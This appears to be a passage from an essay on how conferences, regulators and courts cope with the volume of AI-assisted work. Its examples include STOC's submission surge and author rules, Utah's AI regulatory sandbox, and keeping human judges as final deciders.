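Academic institutions also depend on people's agreement. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a committee of 99 researchers who choose which papers to accept. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC expected many more for 2027 because of AI, so it limited each author to five papers, though this does not limit how many people can submit. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions, slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. That raises each member's share from about 8 papers to 17.

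The committee is worried about more than workload, because AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and a conference is also a place where researchers explain their work to one another. STOC's published rules for authors require every listed author to be human and each paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Reviewers may use AI with the authors' consent, but they remain responsible for their decisions.

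In machine learning, many new authors add to the reviewing work but can't share it. ICLR, a major conference in the field, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its reviewing committee. These papers were about half as likely to be accepted after full review. STOC's committee reports that ICLR's submissions then tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.

AI can get around part of this bottleneck because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. AI can also help reviewers find the interesting papers. But the conference still lasts only a few days, and attendees can follow only so many talks. This limits how fast people can learn what AI has discovered more than how fast anyone can use it, because a company doesn't need a conference's approval to put a faster algorithm into its software.

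### What a rule protects

The case for removing a rule depends on why it exists. Some rules survive mainly because nobody has got round to changing them. A form that asks for an address the government already has protects nobody, and neither did wording that implied animal tests were compulsory after Congress had accepted alternatives. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that companies applying to its sandbox make a similar argument, that lawmakers probably never meant to block their kind of product. If they are right, reform mostly needs attention and staff time, and AI could help by searching statutes for such rules.

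Other rules protect people from harm. Dropping a safety trial saves time whether or not the drug is safe, so the time saved can't by itself justify dropping it. Supporters of a change have to show that something else protects patients equally well, and gathering that evidence takes time. Regulators can sometimes accept more risk when delay also causes deaths, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that restrictions on AI may be worthwhile even though they reduce growth.

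It can be hard to tell which kind a given rule is. Laws that reserve prescribing for doctors protect both patients and doctors' incomes. A check that never seems to find anything may be useless, or it may be why nobody tries to cheat. Temporary waivers such as Utah's are a sensible way to find out, as long as any harm would show up quickly and the state can restore the old rule.

People sometimes value having a human make the decision. Clancy suggests that they could insist on this for final decisions in politics and the courts. Even an AI judge with a perfect record would not satisfy a defendant who wants a person to hear the case. AI could still prepare the files and summarise the evidence, so that each judge could hear more cases. If AI also took over most other work, many more people could train as judges, and the courts could hear far more cases with humans still deciding them.
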